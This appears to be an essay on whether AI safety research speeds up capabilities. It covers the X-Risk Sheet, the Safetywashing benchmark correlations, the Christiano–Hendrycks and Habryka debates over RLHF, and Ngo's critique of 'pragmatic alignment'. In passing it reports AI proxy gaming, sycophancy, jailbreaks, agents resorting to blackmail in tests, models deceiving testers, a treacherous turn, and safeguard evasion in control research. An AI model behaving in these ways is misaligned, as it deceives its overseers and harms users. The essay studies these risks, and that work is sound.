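Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, that researchers can use to apply these ideas to their own papers. Eight of its fifteen questions concern long-term effects. They cover the hazards the work addresses, a future scenario in which it could prevent sudden large-scale loss of life, and whether competition would discourage companies from using it. Six more concern the balance between safety and capabilities. In one, researchers have to name a way their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Another is whether general cognitive ability or education predicts how well people do the task. The last question is for clarifications. Researchers answer eight of the fifteen just by ticking a box or leaving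 it blank, and a tick counts against the work, though not decisively.

One of their examples is a well-known paper on adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. In adversarial training, an attacking program makes small changes to each image to cause as much error as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered images. According to the completed sheet, the method could eventually help with proxy gaming, in which an AI gets a high score on a stand-in for human values without doing what people want. A more robust stand-in would be harder to game. One limitation listed on the sheet is that the small image changes studied in the paper may not resemble the attacks that matter later.

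Hendrycks and Mazeika tick the box for competitive pressures because adversarial training costs more and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Most image classifiers in use were trained without it for these reasons. But because the method reduces accuracy, it does not advance capabilities, so they conclude that it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. Asked for a counterargument, they mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They still leave the capabilities boxes empty because they regard this as a one-off gain outside the scope of the paper.

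That decision shows how much the sheet relies on judgment, since the same technique lowered general performance in one field and raised it in another. In another example, researchers used text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments, they made a popular software library generate text faster with the language model GPT-2, which contributes to capabilities research. The sheet discloses this but treats it as too minor for a tick. All five completed sheets reach a favorable conclusion, and Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote two of the papers. An example of a safety paper that failed the test would have made it clearer where they draw the line.

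### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate the objection that studying some long-term safety problems requires advancing capabilities such as reasoning. They reply that researchers can already make progress on many neglected problems. Plenty of other people are improving general capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for stronger models and use those.

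Another objection comes from teams that believe they have the best motives and should therefore build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they think putting more resources into safety might reduce the risk further.

Safety research could also create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they thought this was mainly a future concern, because many companies did not have a safety research team. They do not argue that capabilities research is bad, and advise against treating safety and capabilities researchers as opponents.

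### Testing safety benchmarks across models

The anomaly detection plot covered one safety measure in one type of model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on language models and many more benchmarks. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks proposed the study. The title refers to presenting capabilities improvements as safety progress.

They began by giving each model a capabilities score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding. They rescaled the results on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most:

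Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each *z* is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. This single score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in test results among 26 chat models and 78.3 percent among 27 base models, which have not yet been further trained as assistants.

Ren and colleagues then used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, to compare the capabilities score with each safety benchmark. At 100 percent, the more capable of any two models always has the safer result, and at −100 percent it always has the less safe one. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. The researchers considered correlations below 40 percent low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

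| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
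| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike, for example in loan decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA, which may not look like safety benchmarks, to study scalable oversight, meaning how people could supervise AI that surpasses them. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks closely track general capabilities. They found similar results using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, where they could estimate it. They did not include anomaly detection, trojans or transparency, which lacked well-established benchmarks.

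These results support the argument that intelligence has mixed effects on safety. The more capable models repeated fewer misconceptions, but they were more sycophantic and contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The results were less favorable to the proposal to model human values instead of preferences, because scores on ETHICS, a benchmark Hendrycks helped create, tracked capabilities at least as closely as scores on the two benchmarks of human preferences. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge of what is moral may depend more on general ability than its moral behavior does, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measurements.

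The link between robustness and capabilities also depended on the test. Scores on ANLI, an older set of language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models, had an 81.5 percent correlation with capabilities, whereas resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capabilities.

Calibration shows how the choice of formula can matter. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy among chat models, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure called root mean square calibration error. Suppose a model is always 70 percent confident and is right 70 percent of the time, while another is always 90 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. For a model with confidence *c* and accuracy *p*, a simple version of the Brier score is

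(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures calibration and is zero for both models. The second term is 0.21 for the first model and 0.09 for the second model. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears better calibrated, although it is only more accurate.

### What the correlations measure

A safety benchmark might also correlate with capabilities if companies gave their newer models both more ability and more safety training. Scores would then rise with capabilities even if the benchmark measured something distinct from them. A benchmark for a danger that developers had not yet trained against would show a low correlation. The correlation would therefore depend on when companies applied safety training as well as on what the benchmark measures.

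Base models provide a partial check because they have not had the later training that shapes how a chatbot behaves. Among base models, capabilities still had a correlation of 69.7 percent with TruthfulQA and −65.6 percent with sycophancy. The timing of later safety training cannot easily explain these correlations. Base models are less useful for checking the jailbreak results, since developers have not yet trained them to refuse harmful requests.

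Ren and colleagues recognize that the correlations can change. They think some older robustness benchmarks may have measured something distinct from capabilities in earlier models, and they advise developers to recheck benchmarks as training techniques change. Their figures come from models released by 2024 and are therefore poor evidence about which benchmarks track capabilities now.

Some improvements on a benchmark may not come from greater capabilities, even if its scores correlate highly with capabilities across models. To check, researchers can keep the underlying model fixed, change one thing, and see whether the safety score improves. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will follow rules like this once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias that includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Performance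 on the clear questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capabilities, yet Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capabilities by design.

They also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive" guide for ML safety research, because plausible arguments for and against each area did not reliably predict the correlations. This is a good reason to measure a benchmark's correlation with capabilities before claiming that it is independent of them. But theory sometimes does predict the result. Hendrycks and Woodside warned in 2022 that the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, which follows from its formula.

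The criticism also does little to address Soares's main concern. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers, whereas he worries about whether its good behavior would survive a large jump in ability. Ren and colleagues themselves say that if dangerous alignment failures persist as models become more capable, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them well.

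## The dispute over avoiding capabilities gains

Researchers can measure whether a safety method also makes models more capable, but the measurement cannot settle whether they should drop the method. In the fourth Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks and Woodside advise researchers to avoid such gains as far as possible. When Hendrycks ran a stream of SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, he asked applicants to summarize that post and the third one, and they could earn bonus points by disagreeing.

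One applicant posted a set of answers online, titled *SERI MATS*, and objected only to the third post. The applicant thought the case for safety culture relied too heavily on Leveson's authority and wanted a poll of experts or some other data. The applicant liked the emphasis on experiments but asked how learning by tinkering would work on a model that deceives its testers. The applicant summarized the fourth post without criticizing it, but hoped to work with Hendrycks and so had some reason to go easy on him, which Paul Christiano did not.

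### Christiano's objection

In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that people treat capabilities and alignment as separate directions when "they're almost the same thing". He said progress in capabilities had also made AI systems safer. A LessWrong user posted the remarks in *Transcript of Sam Altman's Interview Touching on AI Safety*, and Christiano and Hendrycks argued about them in the comments.

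Christiano rejected Altman's main point. He wrote that what matters is how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of ability. Even if very capable systems will understand that they shouldn't kill people, he argued, building them sooner doesn't help, because the weaker systems were never going to kill anyone. His criterion is close to Hendrycks's own standard, the balance between safety and capabilities.

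Christiano agreed with Altman on two narrower points. A smarter AI is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading the strategic situation, although he thought such errors were a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research. A lot of safety work, including robustness and RLHF, also makes AI more useful, and researchers who refused to do any of it would give up realistic approaches to safety for only small delays.

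Hendrycks thought they would lose much less than that. In his view, most research on adversarial robustness does not make models more capable in general, and neither does work on transparency, trojans, anomaly detection or, so far, honesty. He also argued that the safety-capabilities balance is the right standard for judging success, but that researchers should follow a stricter rule when making decisions and keep capabilities gains to a minimum. His reasons were that researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, face commercial pressure, and are good at rationalizing what they already want to do, and that a large field needs a goal it can measure.

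Hendrycks cited InstructGPT as a warning. An alignment team at OpenAI had trained the model with human feedback to follow instructions. He argued that it brought ChatGPT's release forward considerably, which made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano disputed much of Hendrycks's list. He argued that unreliable models and confident falsehoods keep companies from using AI in many products, so robustness or honesty research that works will make AI more valuable. Interpretability research that reveals what a model is doing will probably help people improve it. He expected machine learning researchers to make much of their progress on safety by solving problems that people already have, and such solutions tend to be commercially useful.

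Hendrycks later wrote in the interview thread that he does not equate general capabilities with commercial value. Adversarial training might make a product more attractive, but it lowers accuracy on ImageNet. He could not name a leading model that owed a gain in accuracy to interpretability research. If robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he wrote, capabilities researchers would flood in and safety researchers should work on something else. He accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, which could bring the dangers closer, but he considered the effect very small. He argued that anyone who worried about it too much would have to stop discussing existential risk, since that also draws attention to AI.

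This makes the rule easier to follow, but it weakens the InstructGPT example. The harm Hendrycks describes there came through competition and investment, which depend on commercial value. He can still count InstructGPT as a breach of the rule, because his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions. But customers pay for those qualities, so his distinction is hard to apply to chatbots.

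### The price of acceleration

Christiano wanted to weigh the benefits against the costs. He would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities progress than one unit of safety and none of capabilities, where each unit takes a similar amount of labor to discover. He proposed this score:

Value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. The table applies the formula to Christiano's two options, assuming that one unit of capabilities progress causes one unit of acceleration. The values of X are only illustrative.

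| Project | Safety progress | Acceleration | Value if X = 2 | Value if X = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety with a side effect | 10 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| Safety alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Which project is better changes at X = 9, where both are worth 1. Between 9 and 10, the project with the side effect still does some good, but less than the other one. Above 10, it does net harm.

Christiano also expected the acceleration to be small. He estimated that if 10 percent of researchers worked on safety without worrying about capabilities externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. A 1 percent speedup would shorten ten years of progress by about five weeks. Even another 10 percent of people working directly on capabilities might add only 3 percent, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends so much on computing power. He called this a rough argument,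 but complained that he had seen no reasonable estimates on the other side.

An average like this could miss a single influential result. Hendrycks and Woodside think a small share of research has most of the impact, and another commenter in the thread thought safety researchers had produced an unusually large share of the best ideas, including RLHF. Christiano replied that AI researchers overrate clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had accelerated AI, he thought they had done it almost entirely by training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which they had intended as a capabilities advance.

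Much of this disagreement is about empirical questions, such as how much safety work speeds up AI and how much good work is left for people who avoid side effects. But Hendrycks could accept Christiano's formula and still want a rule. Suppose X is 12, and a researcher who likes the first project guesses that it will cause only half a unit of acceleration. The researcher goes ahead because the project seems to be worth 4, when its true value is −2. A strict rule prevents that mistake. If X is 2, the same rule gives up a project worth 8 for one worth 1. The rule therefore makes most sense if researchers regularly underestimate the acceleration they cause and acceleration does a lot of harm. Christiano thought most of the good arguments for following rules instead of weighing consequences did not apply here.

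Christiano had more sympathy for a rule against deliberately advancing capabilities to study safety problems sooner, because capabilities gains are larger when people aim for them. Safety researchers can also wait until someone else builds a stronger model and make the easy discoveries about it then. If they avoided all work with side effects indefinitely, they would never make many of those discoveries. He was not persuaded by OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for advancing capabilities.

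### How often safety research needs a frontier model

Safety researchers lose little by waiting if they can get useful results from models less capable than frontier models, the most capable of the day. Anthropic has said that it exists largely because safety research needs frontier systems. A 2026 analysis tested this claim on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. It used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how much each one's central result depended on frontier capabilities. The model found enough evidence to score 477 of them.

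| Score | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | A formal definition of reward hacking | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker models were enough | A defense against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama 2 7B and older models | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but the result also held on weaker ones | Tests of whether AI agents resort to blackmail | 32.9% |
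| 4 | The result required a frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules | 2.7% |

Frontier models mattered more in highly cited papers. Of the quarter with the most citations per year, 7.3 percent scored 4 and 47.9 percent scored 3. Scores also varied widely by field. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, whereas 62.5 percent of papers on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9 percent, probably because it is hard to test safeguards on a model too weak to get around them.

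The author scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on only five. They differed by one point on the rest, and none of these disagreements involved a score of 4. In a sample of 100, instructions that favored finding frontier dependence raised the share of 4s only to 5 percent. So the finding that few results required a frontier model is fairly solid, but the one-third figure for score 3 is approximate. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, which may depend most on frontier models.

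These results support the narrower rule, which Hendrycks and Christiano both find reasonable. They do not show that safety research would have gone equally well without capabilities progress, because each model's score is relative to the best models of its time. A model well behind the frontier in 2025 could do far more than the leading models of 2019. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0 percent for 2019–2022 to 61.3 percent in 2023, after capable chatbots became available to study. The analysis also does not measure how much safety research speeds up capabilities, which was the main empirical question in dispute between Hendrycks and Christiano.

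### Human feedback and ChatGPT

RLHF is the most disputed case. Most of the ratings that guide the training come from a second model trained to predict people's preferences.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 25, 2023), Christiano defended his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might eventually fail. He expected it to fail when people cannot evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions, or when an AI behaves well until a treacherous turn. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study those failures and develop fixes.

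Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to profits, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He also thought that avoiding it could backfire, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then rush to catch up. He compared holding back useful methods to opposing improvements to the tax code in order to keep taxes painful and make the public resist new ones.

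Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more credit to the conversational format, the ease of access, and a public that had not noticed how good language models had become.

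Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of ChatGPT's effect than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 percent to that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. Both suspected that drawing more competitors into the field mattered more than the lost weeks.

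The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is mixed. Altman said in the interview that developers had been able to use ChatGPT's underlying model for about ten months before OpenAI made the chatbot, which supports Christiano's emphasis on the format. But a commenter on the transcript assumed that Altman meant text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF, but was only modestly better in comparisons Christiano had seen. Those comparisons are the closest to a direct test, although OpenAI might also have changed the training data.

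Habryka later cited the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. His account of its training relied on another user's guess, and one reply blamed poor training instead. RLHF probably made ChatGPT better behaved and therefore easier to release, but none of this shows that a chatbot carefully trained on good examples would have failed.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His first point also applies to the harm, because getting RLHF early gave companies a useful method sooner, even if it also helped safety researchers.

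### "Pragmatic alignment" and whether the rule can hold

The argument later widened from one method to the whole field. Richard Ngo (2026) argues in *What Just Happened?* that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, and the Center for AI Safety had once recommended his reading course.

Ngo blames what he calls "pragmatic alignment", a community whose members justified their work by its expected effects on the future and almost never challenged people who misused such arguments. He does not mean Hendrycks's Pragmatic AI Safety, which tells researchers to avoid capabilities gains. He apologizes to Hendrycks for reusing the word "pragmatic" and says the earlier term seems to have fallen out of use. Hendrycks was still pursuing the idea behind it in 2024, when he proposed the study of safetywashing.

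Ngo's history covers three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for larger language models partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model able to discuss human values. John Schulman, one of Hendrycks's co-authors on the 2021 paper, justified WebGPT on safety grounds, saying that a model able to look things up on the internet would be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Under Hendrycks's division of truthfulness, Schulman's reasoning would have looked doubtful, because looking things up makes a model more accurate but no more likely to report what it believes.

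Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Ngo quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying of Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This remark counts against Christiano's view that imitation would have done almost as well. Anthropic's first paper presented training a general-purpose assistant as a direct way to tackle alignment. Ngo objects that its researchers were inventing the assistant so that they would have something to align.

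Another piece of Ngo's evidence is weaker. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo can use this result against Christiano only if the larger model had already learned from good examples. He adds that detail to OpenAI's sentence, citing a figure in the paper. He also relays a caution from Beth Barnes, another researcher, that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people rating it.

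Ngo especially criticizes the claim that faster progress now prevents a more dangerous jump later. Safety researchers have used this claim to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. That assumption fails if they speed up everything.

This account supports Hendrycks's worry that researchers will talk themselves into work that advances capabilities, but it comes from one participant, relies partly on memory, and makes claims about other people's motives that are hard to check. Ngo retracted a criticism of Amodei over the publication of a paper, and he does not claim to be confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world. An earlier post, *"Pessimization" Is Just Ordinary Failure*, criticizes his broader idea that activist groups tend to bring about the opposite of their goals, and argues that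 ordinary failures explain most such cases. Safety researchers may simply have misjudged how much chatbots would matter, a mistake that a rule against capabilities gains would also guard against.

But the same history gives reason to doubt that researchers would follow such a rule. The rule works only if someone decides what counts as a capabilities gain and colleagues object when a powerful person ignores that decision. Ngo says the alignment community was too afraid to criticize powerful people. He tried for some time to rescue the distinction between alignment and capabilities, then gave up. He now favors research aimed at deep scientific understanding, by people who state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong, though this standard is even harder to measure than Hendrycks's.

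Some people have limited what they share to avoid advancing AI capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its research private by default for this reason. A researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, more than a year before it became common, but did not publicize it widely. Ngo notes that the people who make these sacrifices tend to be outsiders with few resources.

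The first commenter on *What Just Happened?* said that members of a research group called ACS discussed ways to make language models better at reasoning and at acting as agents in early 2023, but published none of it. This restraint earned the group almost no credit and led to trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another commenter replied that anyone who expects faster progress to kill them should find it easy to hold back. The first commenter doubted that most people could keep refusing money and status, and expected their beliefs to shift until the rewarding choice seemed harmless. If so, the rule against advancing capabilities will be weakest at the richest companies, unless funders and employers start to reward people for choosing not to do such work.
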